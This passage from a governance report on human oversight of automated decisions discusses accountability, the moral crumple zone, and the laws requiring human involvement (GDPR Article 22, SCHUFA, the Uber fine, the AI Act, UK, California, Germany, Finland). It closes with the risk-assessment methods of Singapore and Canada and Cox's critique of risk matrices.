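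The second condition is tracing. For each relevant action of the system, it must be possible to identify at least one person who designs, develops or uses the system and knows what it can and cannot do. That person must also understand that others may rightly hold them to account for what it does, and be capable of meeting that responsibility.

Robodebt met neither condition. Averaging ignored what a person earned in each fortnight, which was the fact that mattered in law. The lawyers who saw this problem and the ministers who could have rejected the rule were different people.

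Tracking is hard to apply when reasons conflict. The agency wants to save money and the claimant needs to be paid, and tracking does not determine which reason should prevail. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci recommend mapping everyone's reasons to reveal such conflicts, and leave further development to future work. Tracing is easier to use. A manager can pick one wrong decision and ask who could have explained it beforehand, and whether that person had the power to prevent it.

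### The moral crumple zone

If an organisation has not settled in advance who answers for a decision, blame may fall on whoever was closest to the error. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied several well-known accidents involving automated systems and the press coverage of them. She uses "moral crumple zone" for cases in which people wrongly attribute responsibility to someone who had limited control over the system. EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography, explains that while a car's crumple zone protects the driver, a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest operator. Porter and colleagues describe a legal counterpart, the "liability sink". For example, a doctor who follows a system's wrong recommendation may bear all the liability, partly because she is the easiest person to sue.

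A fatal accident in Arizona in March 2018 tests the idea. An Uber test car in self-driving mode hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed the road. An Uber employee sat at the wheel, there to take over if needed, so this was a case of supervision. Chiodo and colleagues reconstruct the last seconds before the crash from the official accident report.

| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
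| 6 | The driver is looking down, allegedly at her phone |
| 5.6 | The software detects Herzberg, then repeatedly misclassifies her, for example as a vehicle or a bicycle |
| 1.5 | The software first predicts a collision |
| 0.2 | The driver receives her first warning |
| 0.02 | The driver takes the wheel |

The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, so she alone bore criminal liability, as Porter and colleagues point out.

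The case only partly fits Elish's idea. The driver had some control, since she could have watched the road and braked, and Porter and colleagues accept that she was negligent. She deserved some of the blame, but so did others. The car had driven itself for 19 minutes without giving her anything to do, yet Uber expected her to keep her hands just above the wheel and her foot just above the brake the whole time. The software gave her almost no warning. Uber had also chosen to test unfinished features on public roads, and Arizona had allowed such tests in order to attract technology companies. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think it fair to assign some moral blame to both Uber and Arizona, along with a duty to explain their choices to Herzberg's relatives and the public.

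A reviewer can be at fault and still serve as a crumple zone, if punishing her ends the inquiry into everyone else. Before a benefit agency disciplines a caseworker for missing a doctor's letter, it can plant the same error in her colleagues' files. If nine out of ten colleagues miss it too, the agency should look for the main fault in the process.

### Whether reviewers feel responsible

A reviewer may have a duty and yet not feel responsible, which may affect how carefully she checks. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Don't blame me* with 274 people recruited online. Each participant watched ten 40-second flights by a delivery drone. In each flight, the drone got into difficulty, for instance because of bad weather, and the participant had up to seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all.

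A simulated AI system left all six actions available to one group of participants. For the other groups, it greyed out unsafe actions, leaving four, two or one available. The best action was always available, but on the last flight every action led to a crash. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they agreed that they were responsible for the crash.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Own responsibility | Lower with one available action than with two, four or six; no significant difference among those three |
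| Developer's responsibility | No significant difference between groups |
| Correct decisions on the first nine flights | More with one available action; no significant difference among the other groups |
| Rejecting every action | Fewer than 2 per cent of decisions |

The number of available actions had a large effect on people's sense of their own responsibility. The published test statistic (*H* = 98.87) implies that it accounts for roughly 36 per cent of the variation in the ranked answers. The results on the AI system's responsibility are less clear. Faas and colleagues report a small but significant difference between the group with one action and the group with six, although they describe these judgements as unchanged in their abstract.

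Participants who had only one option felt less responsible but did not assign more responsibility to the developer. In an organisation, a reviewer could similarly stop feeling responsible without anyone more senior feeling more so. A clerk who can only accept or reject a proposed refund is in much the same position as these participants.

The ratings measure how responsible people felt, not whether they were right to feel that way. Participants with several options felt more responsible for the final crash, although nobody could have prevented it. They had also made more mistakes on earlier flights, and some may have been thinking of those crashes. The task was a simulation with no real consequences, and the participants were not trained overseers. Still, the result suggests that an organisation could make reviewers feel responsible by offering them choices that change nothing, which Faas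 and colleagues call "pseudo-choices" and warn against. They also ask whether requiring an overseer makes sense if decisions improve only once she has no real choice left.

Accepting responsibility may not change behaviour. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* describes research on people's readiness to retake control of a self-driving car. Those who trusted the system more were less likely to stay alert enough to take over. Respondents generally accepted that they were responsible, but their sense of agency had no significant effect on whether they intended to intervene. A caseworker's signature under "I take responsibility for this decision" is therefore weak evidence that she has checked the file.

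### Naming a responsible person in advance

British financial regulation assigns responsibility to named people in advance. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began with banks in 2016, regulators approve the people in the most senior posts, and each has a written statement of their responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in a senior manager's area, regulators can penalise her personally, but only if they show that she failed to take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position. A senior manager can therefore be responsible for an automated lending system without having seen any of its decisions.

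Buying the system from somebody else does not remove this duty. In 2018 a failed move to a new computer system locked many customers of the British bank TSB out of their accounts. The Prudential Regulation Authority, a financial regulator, fined the bank's former chief information officer £81,620 in 2023. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to ensure that TSB managed its supplier properly.

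A contract with a vendor mainly settles which party bears the cost. As Porter and colleagues note, contractual duties rarely extend to third parties, so the claimant usually cannot rely on the agency's contract to sue the vendor. The contract may also cap the vendor's liability. Suppose the agency pays £200,000 a year for its software and the cap is one year's fees. If a software fault caused 120 wrongful stops costing £5,000 each, the loss would be £600,000, and the vendor would cover at most a third.

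Early information from the vendor is also more useful to the agency than compensation after an error. The contract should require the vendor to disclose known weaknesses, announce changes before they take effect, provide the records needed to reconstruct a decision, and help find every similar case after an error. Without these terms, the agency has to explain decisions that only the vendor understands.

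In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal considered a case in which a company denied responsibility for its software. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It told him that passengers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. Another page on the website ruled out such refunds after travel, and the airline refused to pay.

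Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It held the company responsible for all the information on its website, whether from a chatbot or an ordinary page. It also found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered the company to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

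The tribunal deals with small claims, and its decisions do not bind other courts. But it applied the ordinary test for negligence, without needing a new theory of AI. It also did not need to establish which employee or supplier had made the mistake. A company can therefore pay such a claim without having anyone in charge of preventing similar mistakes.

### What an accountable owner must be able to do

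The accountable owner's job is to prevent the next error. Her role, like a caseworker's, must meet Porter and colleagues' criteria for fairness: the duty must be clear, suited to the context, achievable with the support she has, and free of conflict with her other duties. For example, a director has a conflict if her bonus depends on how many benefits the agency stops.

The owner first has to see how the process performs. For the benefit software, that means catch rates and false overrides, the number of decisions nobody read, the results of samples and appeals for each group of claimants, the length of the queue, and every change to the rule or model. She also needs to hear about things that don't fit in a monthly table, such as a lawyer's doubts or a tribunal ruling against the agency. Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that good oversight depends on relationships among the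 staff who use a system, its developers and the people it affects. An owner who hears only from the vendor is likely to learn about problems well after caseworkers and claimants have noticed them.

The owner should be able to change the threshold, the rule, the reviewers' screen, the time allowed for each file and the level of human responsibility. In many organisations, somebody else controls the budget. If the finance director removes two of the five caseworkers, the owner must be able to refuse to run the system on the old terms, or to record that the director has accepted the additional errors, in which case the director also answers for them.

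She also needs the power to stop the system at any hour without a committee's approval, and a deputy who can do the same when she is away. For the benefit agency, a stop has to cover past decisions as well as new ones, so that the agency can suspend debt collection and resume payments while staff investigate. She should decide when the system restarts, after somebody has explained the fault to her.

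An organisation can check that the owner has these powers by reviewing a wrongful decision from the previous month with her. She should be able to explain how it happened, identify the change that would prevent a repeat, and order that change herself. If she cannot, the organisation should give her the missing power or name someone who has it. When she leaves, her successor should receive a record of each threshold and rule she approved, the number of errors she expected from it, and her reasons for accepting them.

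## The minimum of human involvement that the law requires

For some decisions the law requires a person to take part, so an accountable owner cannot choose freely among the five levels. An organisation may involve people more than the law requires, but not less.

Each rule has a trigger that determines which decisions it covers, and requires some human act, such as reconsidering a refusal on request. Most rules also have a test of whether that act was real. The main rules compare as follows, as of autumn 2026.

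| Law | Trigger | Required human act | Test of whether it was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law (GDPR, Article 22) | A solely automated decision with a legal or similarly significant effect | A person decides, unless an exception applies; then usually review on request | Authority and competence to change the decision, after considering all relevant data |
| EU AI Act, for most uses from December 2027 | Use of AI for a listed purpose, such as benefits, credit or hiring | People oversee the system, though not necessarily each case | Competence, training, authority and support |
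| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | As under Article 22 | Review on request; stricter rules for sensitive data | "Meaningful" involvement |
| California's privacy rules, from January 2027 | A business replaces human decisions on matters such as loans, housing or jobs | An opt-out or, in many cases, an appeal to a person | The reviewer understands the output, considers other relevant information and can change the result |
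| German general administrative law | A fully automated official decision | An official decides wherever the law leaves room for judgement | No separate test |
| Finnish administrative law | A fully automated official decision | An official assesses whatever needs individual consideration | No separate test |

### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has a legal effect on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The article covers fixed rules as well as learned models. Stopping a disability benefit has a legal effect because it ends an entitlement. Refusing a loan may not change the applicant's legal position but may still affect her just as much. A decision about a £20 refund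 will rarely have such a serious effect, so the shop can normally use any of the five levels.

An organisation may leave a significant decision to software if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. When it relies on a law, the law must provide suitable safeguards. If the decision uses health data or other sensitive data, the organisation also needs either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. The benefit agency's software processes medical reports, so in practice the agency needs specific legislation before it lets the software stop payments on its own.

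Article 22 doesn't cover advised decisions, or case-by-case approval if the reviewer really considers each case. Under referral, the software decides the clear cases alone, so the agency needs an exception for those even if caseworkers read every other file. This includes automatic grants, because Article 22 applies to favourable and unfavourable decisions alike, though claimants who get their money have little reason to complain. Supervision is unlikely to remove the need for an exception, since a manager who watches the totals takes no part in individual decisions. Where an exception applies, the minimum is after-the-fact review, usually with a right to human intervention on request.

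Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, a person's involvement counts only if it is more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. A caseworker who sees only a score and a proposed result would fail this test even if she could reject the proposal. A 2025 draft from the Dutch authority adds that reviewers must also overrule the decision when the case calls for it, according to the summary in PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*.

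### When a score counts as the decision

Lenders often buy a score from another company and have their own staff send the refusal. The Court of Justice of the European Union considered this arrangement in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. When she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, it gave her only general information and said that its customers made the decisions.

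The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It reasoned that applicants would otherwise face a gap in legal protection, because the lender could not explain the score and SCHUFA could say it had made no decision. The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so an organisation can breach it even if nobody objects.

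The ruling gives no figure for "draws strongly", but the German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all loan applications. *Der teuerste Satz des Jahres lautet*, a column in the German finance magazine Cash.Online, concludes that a mouse click is not a weighing of the case, and advises firms to count how often staff correct the software. That count is a sensible start, but careful reviewers of an accurate system will rarely disagree with it, as the earlier arithmetic on agreement rates showed. If the benefit agency bought a fraud score from a vendor, a better defence would be a record of what its caseworkers looked at besides the score.

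Regulators and courts have since ruled on other automated credit checks. PPC Land reports that in September 2025 Austria's data protection authority ruled automated credit scoring indicators unlawful under Article 22. In August 2026 a Berlin court upheld an order against a solar firm that ran automated credit checks before visiting customers' homes.

### The Uber fine

The largest penalty so far for breaking Article 22 followed a complaint on behalf of Uber drivers in France. One driver, Brahim Ben Ali, worked for Uber from 2015 to 2019 and helped to organise protests against the company. According to Swissinfo's *Uber-Fahrer*, Uber then blocked his account without giving a reason. Convinced that an algorithm had made the decision, he turned to the French data protection authority, the CNIL. In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, brought a collective complaint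 to the CNIL on behalf of 171 drivers. The Dutch authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), led the investigation because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam.

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority (AP) fined Uber €824,990,000. It found that software alone had deactivated drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022, and that Uber had not told drivers enough about this. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, describes these findings in *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Sterling reports Uber's response for Reuters in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*.

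| Reason for deactivation | The AP's finding | Uber's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected fraud | Software suspended accounts temporarily | Suspensions were usually brief, and no permanent deactivation took place without human review |
| Low customer ratings | Software suspended accounts temporarily, and closed them permanently if ratings stayed low | Uber never automated permanent deactivation |

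The signs of fraud included needless detours that raised the fare and trips that a driver accepted but apparently never meant to complete. Either could have an innocent explanation, such as a closed road, and a person could have asked about it before the driver lost income. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) refers to a "complete absence of human intervention". The AP therefore did not have to decide how much human involvement is enough, and the case gives little guidance on reviewers who are present but careless.

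When a person has to act depends on whether an exception applies. The law firm Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) concludes that a human must remain available to step in when someone feels that automation has treated them unfairly. That describes the safeguard required under an exception, but it is too weak where no exception applies. PPC Land quotes the AP's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, as saying that Uber's decisions "should have been looked at first by a human being".

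Uber calls the fine disproportionate and says that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts because of low ratings in 2021. The fine comes to about €6.5 million per driver, but the count of 126 leaves out other years and all temporary suspensions, and the AP has not published a total. The legal maximum also depends on turnover, not on the number of people affected. PPC Land puts Uber's 2025 turnover at about €44.5 billion, so the 4 per cent cap was about €1.78 billion, and the fine was less than half of that.

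Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling. According to The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*, the appeal is expected to test whether software ever closed accounts permanently on its own. Uber's public statements on this are hard to reconcile. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*, reports Uber as saying it "no longer" did so, which suggests that it once had, though the wording may be the reporter's. Even if Uber wins on this point, the temporary suspensions remain at issue, and a court may have to decide whether a short loss of income is a significant effect. The amount of the fine could also change. PPC Land cites a May 2026 analysis that found courts had annulled, or companies were challenging, close to 40 per cent of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced by then. A Swiss group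 that helped the drivers is preparing a class action for compensation.

Smaller firms may fall short of the legal minimum without knowing it. In October 2026 the Dutch data protection authority (AP) reported on 29 debt collection agencies in the Netherlands, some of which estimate people's ability to pay from bank details and social media. Metro's *Privacywaakhond waarschuwt* (2026) says the AP found that software made some of the agencies' decisions alone, and that agencies often did not know which rules applied. The AP thinks unlawful automation is probably already widespread in the trade. The trade association agreed that a person should assess decisions with serious consequences, but said it could not yet judge whether the sample was typical of its members.

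### The proposed change to Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The proposal would have replaced the individual right with a list of conditions under which organisations may automate decisions. A lender that could employ loan officers may struggle to show that automated refusals are "necessary" for a contract. Under the Commission's text, the possibility of a human decision would not have counted against the lender.

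PPC Land believes the Uber case would have looked different under that text. But the difference may be smaller than this suggests, because Uber would still have had to show that deactivation was necessary for its contracts and offer the safeguards. The separate finding that Uber had not informed drivers would also stand.

The member states, acting through the Council of the EU, then moved back towards the existing law. The campaign group EDRi, in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), welcomed a draft from early 2026 that appeared to drop the structural changes to Article 22. Barczentewicz, a critic of the regulators, describes a May draft in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). That draft restored the "right not to be subject" to automated decisions, and with it the prohibition in principle from the SCHUFA case. It kept the clarification about contracts only in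 a recital, an explanatory passage that guides interpretation but is not binding like the articles.

The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Talks begin once the European Parliament has settled its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. The present Article 22 applies until the two agree, and an organisation planning a new system should not count on a looser version of the article.

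### What the EU's AI Act adds

Unlike Article 22, which covers decisions, the AI Act regulates systems. Its strictest duties apply to a list of "high-risk" uses, which includes assessing whether people qualify for public benefits, scoring their creditworthiness, and choosing whom to hire or dismiss, but not handling retail refunds.

Article 14 requires the developer to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it behaves abnormally, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The developer must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act names. Awareness is a modest requirement, given how many errors experienced radiologists missed, but the general requirement that oversight be effective is stricter.

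Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The organisation must also monitor the system, suspend its use if it presents a risk to people's health, safety or rights, and keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. If the benefit agency bought its software, the vendor would be responsible for providing a screen on which a caseworker can reverse a proposal, and the agency for giving her the training and authority to do so.

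Neither article requires a person to approve every decision. An agency could satisfy both through supervision alone and still break Article 22 of the GDPR, so it has to check its process against each law separately. The AI Act is stricter about one use, the remote identification of people by their faces or other biometric features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two qualified people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for policing and migration.

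The Act also does not cover programs that only carry out rules written entirely by people. This would probably exclude Robodebt's software, despite the damage it did.

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in the AI part of the Omnibus package, adopted on 29 June 2026 according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* attributes the postponement to delays in the technical standards, official guidance and national authorities that companies need. The postponement does not affect Article 22, which already applies to the same benefit decisions.

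### The United Kingdom's looser rule

Britain kept Article 22 in its law after leaving the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since February 2026 an organisation has been able to automate most significant decisions without showing that a contract, a law or explicit consent allows it. Mills & Reeve point out that it can now rely on its "legitimate interests", a much more flexible ground. It must tell people about the decisions, let them make representations and contest the result, and provide human intervention if they ask.

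The general ban remains only for decisions that use sensitive data. A British lender can therefore refuse loans automatically based on income and payment history, but an agency that decides disability benefits from medical files must still meet conditions close to the EU's. Mills & Reeve note that Uber's process might still have been unlawful in Britain, because the safeguards apply there too.

With the change, a person might become involved only after the lender has refused a customer, and only if the customer asks. Few customers may ask, judging by how few health insurance denials Americans appeal.

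The Act defines a decision as solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it, and anyone assessing this must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the result. In its guidance on AI, the Information Commissioner's Office, the British regulator, says that for involvement to be meaningful, reviewers must weigh up and interpret the recommendation, consider all the available data and other relevant factors, and have the authority and competence to overrule the system. If they routinely agree with it and cannot show that they have genuinely assessed its output, the regulator may treat the decisions as solely automated. This puts the burden of proof on the organisation, so the agency needs the fuller log described earlier.

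### California's privacy and employment rules

California has no general ban on automated decisions, but its privacy agency has rules for businesses that use technology to replace, or substantially replace, human decision-making about loans, housing, education, work or health care. The rules took effect in 2026, but businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions.

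Under the rules, a decision counts as human only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision on the basis of that analysis. If she meets these conditions, the rules on automated decisions do not apply. Otherwise, the business must give people notice before using the technology, explain on request how the technology reached the result, and let them opt out. In many cases the business can replace the opt-out with an appeal to a qualified person with the power to overturn the decision.

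A doctor who signs a batch of denials without opening a patient record would fail this test, because she considered only the output. The rules cover businesses, so they do not apply to a public benefit agency.

Employers must also follow SB 947, a newer statute on the use of automated systems to discipline and dismiss workers, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026. He had vetoed an earlier bill, SB 7, in October 2025. SB 7 would have prohibited employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss a worker or deactivate her account. Employers who relied "primarily" on software would have needed a human reviewer to gather other relevant evidence, such as managers' evaluations or the worker's personnel file.

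### Laws that turn on discretion

Under the laws above, the human involvement required depends mainly on how much a decision affects somebody. In Germany and Finland, it also depends on whether the decision calls for individual judgement. The more an official there has to weigh, the less the state may leave to a computer, even if little is at stake.

Under Germany's general law on administrative procedure, an authority may issue a fully automated decision only if legislation permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of judgement. Discretion means the official may choose between outcomes, such as whether or not to impose a penalty. A margin of judgement means she has some latitude in deciding whether a vague condition applies, such as whether a candidate is suitable for a post.

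German social security law has a different test, which matters for the disability benefit. An authority may automate a decision unless there is a reason for an official to handle the individual case. It must also consider relevant facts the claimant supplies that the automated process would not have found, such as that she was in hospital when her form was due.

The tax code goes further and requires a form of referral. Officials must examine the returns that the tax authority's risk system flags, and the system must also pick enough cases at random for them to examine in full.

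Finland adopted general rules on automated decisions by public authorities in 2023. An authority may decide a matter automatically if it has assessed in advance that nothing in the matter requires case-by-case consideration, or if an official has already assessed the parts that do. The program must follow rules that people drew up in advance, which in effect excludes models that learn their own rules. The person affected must generally be able to demand a free review by a human.

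The second Finnish option allows people and software to share the work on a single case. For example, if the benefit rules excuse a late form when the claimant had a good reason, software can check the date, an official can judge the reason, and software can then issue the decision. An official would also have to judge how far a claimant can walk on a bad day.

These tests are easier to apply than one based on effects, because a lawyer can look in the rule for words such as "reasonable" or "suitable". They also avoid sending reviewers cases where human judgement adds little, such as comparing two dates. However, the result depends on who classifies the question. Robodebt's designers treated income as a matter of calculation, although working out what a person had earned in each fortnight often meant weighing incomplete evidence. A legislature can also remove the need for judgement by deleting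 the "good reason" clause, which makes automation lawful but also makes the rule harsher. Canada's federal government instead ties human involvement to a system's assessed impact.

### Does the word "solely" invite token reviewers?

Organisations can cheaply avoid a ban on solely automated decisions by adding a person who clicks to approve each one. At £15 an hour, spending half a minute on each of 10,000 proposed benefit stops costs the agency about £1,250 in wages. Proper reviews at £30 each would cost £300,000. If both count as human involvement, the law gives the agency a financial reason to choose the worse one, and claimants may lose the safeguards they would have had if the process were openly automated. Green's wider criticism that oversight policies legitimise flawed systems applies especially here.

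Defenders of the ban reply that merely clicking to approve a decision has never been enough human involvement. The European guidelines, the British regulator and the Californian rules all exclude token review, and so have courts. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the cases of drivers whom Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court was not convinced that their role was much more than symbolic. Under the SCHUFA ruling, the ban still applies if a clerk at the bank makes the final decision but follows the score almost every time.

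This answers the objection in theory, but enforcement is slow and rare. The French drivers complained in 2020 and the fine came in 2026, even though the AP found that no human had taken part at all. Token review is much harder to detect from outside, because the file contains a name and a time. Between 2018 and 2023 the Dutch authority imposed fines in 0.03 per cent of cases, according to European Data Protection Board figures cited by PPC Land. An organisation that expects no inspection still has a reason to choose the £1,250 version.

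Another response is to relax the ban and rely on safeguards, as Britain has done. A lender that may openly automate its decisions doesn't need a clerk to nominally approve them, and can spend the money it saves on better appeals. But the people affected then have to find the errors themselves, and they have to know that they can ask for a human to intervene. In a survey published by the AP in April 2026, nearly two in five Dutch residents did not know they had this right.

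A third approach ties the duties to the use of the software, whether or not a person takes part. The AI Act does this for its listed uses, and SB 7 would have done it for employers who relied primarily on an automated system. An organisation then gains nothing by adding a token reviewer, because its duties stay the same. This seems the best answer to the problem of incentives, though regulators must still judge whether the oversight works. None of these laws sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch or a minimum time they must spend on each case. An organisation that has tested its reviewers with planted errors would have better evidence of meaningful involvement than any of these laws expressly requires.

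## How senior leaders match the level to the application

The law usually sets only a minimum, so senior leaders have to choose among the levels it allows. The EDPS (2026) advises organisations to match oversight to risk, with formal and robust procedures for high-risk decisions and lighter ones for the rest. This advice leaves open how to measure risk and which level of human responsibility suits each degree of risk. Singapore and Canada have published methods that address both questions.

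### Singapore's matrix

Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) offers companies a voluntary method in its *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020). A company first weighs what it wants from automation against the risks. It then places the decision in a four-cell matrix, according to whether the severity and probability of harm are high or low. Each company defines harm for its own field, since a wrong diagnosis harms people differently from a poor clothing recommendation.

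PDPC does not assign a level of human involvement to any cell of its general matrix, so any version with a level in all four cells goes further than PDPC did. It assigns a level only in a worked example, an online shop that recommends food products based on what customers have browsed and bought. A poor recommendation does little harm because customers still decide whether to buy, so PDPC concludes that nobody needs to be in the loop. It bases this conclusion on the low severity alone, since it accepts that the probability of a poor recommendation could be high or low.

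Boards most need the missing entries. Software that wrongly stops 2 per cent of disability benefits combines high severity with low probability, and PDPC gives no answer for that combination. It adds other factors in a footnote: whether the harm is physical or intangible, whether it is reversible, whether the person affected can obtain recourse, and whether human involvement is feasible or meaningful. In high-speed financial trading, for example, nobody could approve each trade in time.

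The World Economic Forum's *Companion to the Model AI Governance Framework* (2020), prepared with Singapore's regulators, adds some rules of thumb. It recommends a person in the loop where human judgement can significantly improve the decision, such as pricing a million-dollar commodity bid, and nobody in the loop where software makes thousands or millions of small decisions, such as daily restocking in shops. For "over the loop", it suggests that staff review results in which the software has low confidence. This is referral of individual cases, so following the advice does not give anyone the job of watching the system as a whole.

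### Grab's trip allocations

PDPC illustrates its method with Grab, a Singapore company that offers rides, food delivery and electronic payments. Grab's software decides which driver gets which trip. It uses data on the types of trip drivers prefer, where they like to start and end their day, and other habits to improve matches and reduce cancellations.

Grab makes over 5,000 allocations a minute. It concluded that people could not review so many in time, and that trying to would make the service slower and more expensive for customers. It also found that a poor match often does little or no harm to life. Grab therefore decided to have nobody in the loop, but it continuously reviews the model's performance.

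Grab handles too many trips for people to approve each match. Even at ten seconds per trip, it would need more than 830 reviewers working at the same time. But Grab's choice to leave people out is defensible mainly because a poor match does little harm. If a poor match could kill somebody, the same volume would be a reason to slow the system down, limit what it can do or not use it at all.

Grab's measure of harm is narrow, however. PDPC warns that some risks appear only at group level. A driver who gets slightly worse trips all year may lose substantial income, even though no single allocation looks harmful. Grab's reasoning also applies only to allocations, but the company uses AI to identify fraudulent transactions as well. Blocking a driver's account for suspected fraud is the kind of decision for which the Dutch authority fined Uber.

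### Canada's impact levels

Canada's federal government uses a compulsory questionnaire instead of a matrix. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies to decisions that affect people's legal rights, privileges or interests. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive covers software that assists an officer as well as software that decides alone. A department therefore cannot avoid the questionnaire by adding a human reviewer.

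The questionnaire is the Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. As of May 2026 it has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about measures to reduce the risk, worth up to 77.

| Subject of the risk questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|
| Project | 22 |
| System | 17 |
| Algorithm | 15 |
| Type of decision | 8 |
| Impact, including on rights, health and income | 52 |
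| Data | 55 |

The department expresses its risk score as a percentage of the maximum. If it earns at least 80 per cent of the points for reducing risk, it deducts 15 per cent from the risk score. The result determines the impact level. The table's requirements for human involvement and approval come from the directive's 2023 text.

| Impact level | Score | Typical effects | Human involvement | Who approves the system |
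|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Reversible and brief | Software may decide alone | No special approval |
| II | 26–50% | Probably reversible and short-term | Software may decide alone | No special approval |
| III | 51–75% | Hard to reverse and ongoing | People intervene at specific points, and a person makes the final decision | The department's deputy head |
| IV | 76–100% | Irreversible and perpetual | As at level III | The Treasury Board |

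The government has since revised and renumbered the directive, but under the Secretariat's 2026 instructions, the extent of human involvement still depends on the impact level. Departments must publish their assessment results. For example, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* gives a score of 30 points to a system that sorts and triages large data sets. This puts the system at level I, so it may decide without direct human involvement.

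Departments completing the questionnaire must consider many risks and record their answers. But because the points are added together, severe harm does not by itself guarantee that a person decides. A system with the maximum score for impact and type of decision, but no points for anything else, would have 60 of 169 points, or 36 per cent. That would put it at level II, where the software may decide alone. Few real systems would score zero on everything else.

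Measures to reduce risk can also remove the requirement for a person. A system with 98 risk points scores 58 per cent, which is level III. If the department earns the 15 per cent deduction for such measures, the score falls to 49 per cent, which is level II. The deduction may be fair if the measures work, but departments earn it for having them, whether or not they prevent errors. The Secretariat also tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring answer when they do not know the right one, so a department that knows less about its system may get a lower score. An organisation that copies the questionnaire should choose the highest-scoring answer when it does not know.

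### What a risk matrix can get wrong

Risk matrices in general can give very different risks the same rating, or rate a smaller risk above a larger one, because they sort quantities into a few categories. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox described this weakness in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). He calculated that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than a tenth of randomly chosen pairs of hazards.

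Suppose a board calls any loss above £1,000 severe and any chance of error above 5 per cent high. It then rates four hypothetical decisions.

| Decision | Loss from an error | Chance of an error | Cell: severity, probability | Average loss per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | £900 | 60% | Low, high | £540 |
| B | £1,100 | 6% | High, high | £66 |
| C | £500,000 | 4% | High, low | £20,000 |
| D | £1,100 | 0.1% | High, low | £1.10 |

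Decision B gets the worst rating, although A's average loss is about 8 times as large and C's about 300 times as large. C and D fall in the same cell, although C's average loss is about 18,000 times D's. Many automated decisions carry rare severe harms and frequent small ones, and Cox found that risk matrices can do worse than random choice under these conditions.

Cox recommended using matrices with caution, and there is a good case for keeping them. A board may have to sort dozens of decisions in one meeting, often without reliable probabilities, and a matrix gives its members a common vocabulary. That supports using one for initial sorting, to separate the decisions that worry nobody from those that need analysis, but it is a weak reason to use one to set the level for a benefit stop. For that, the board should use the net-gain formula and consider the worst case separately, because an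 average can make a rare disaster look acceptable.

### Risk factors for AI agents

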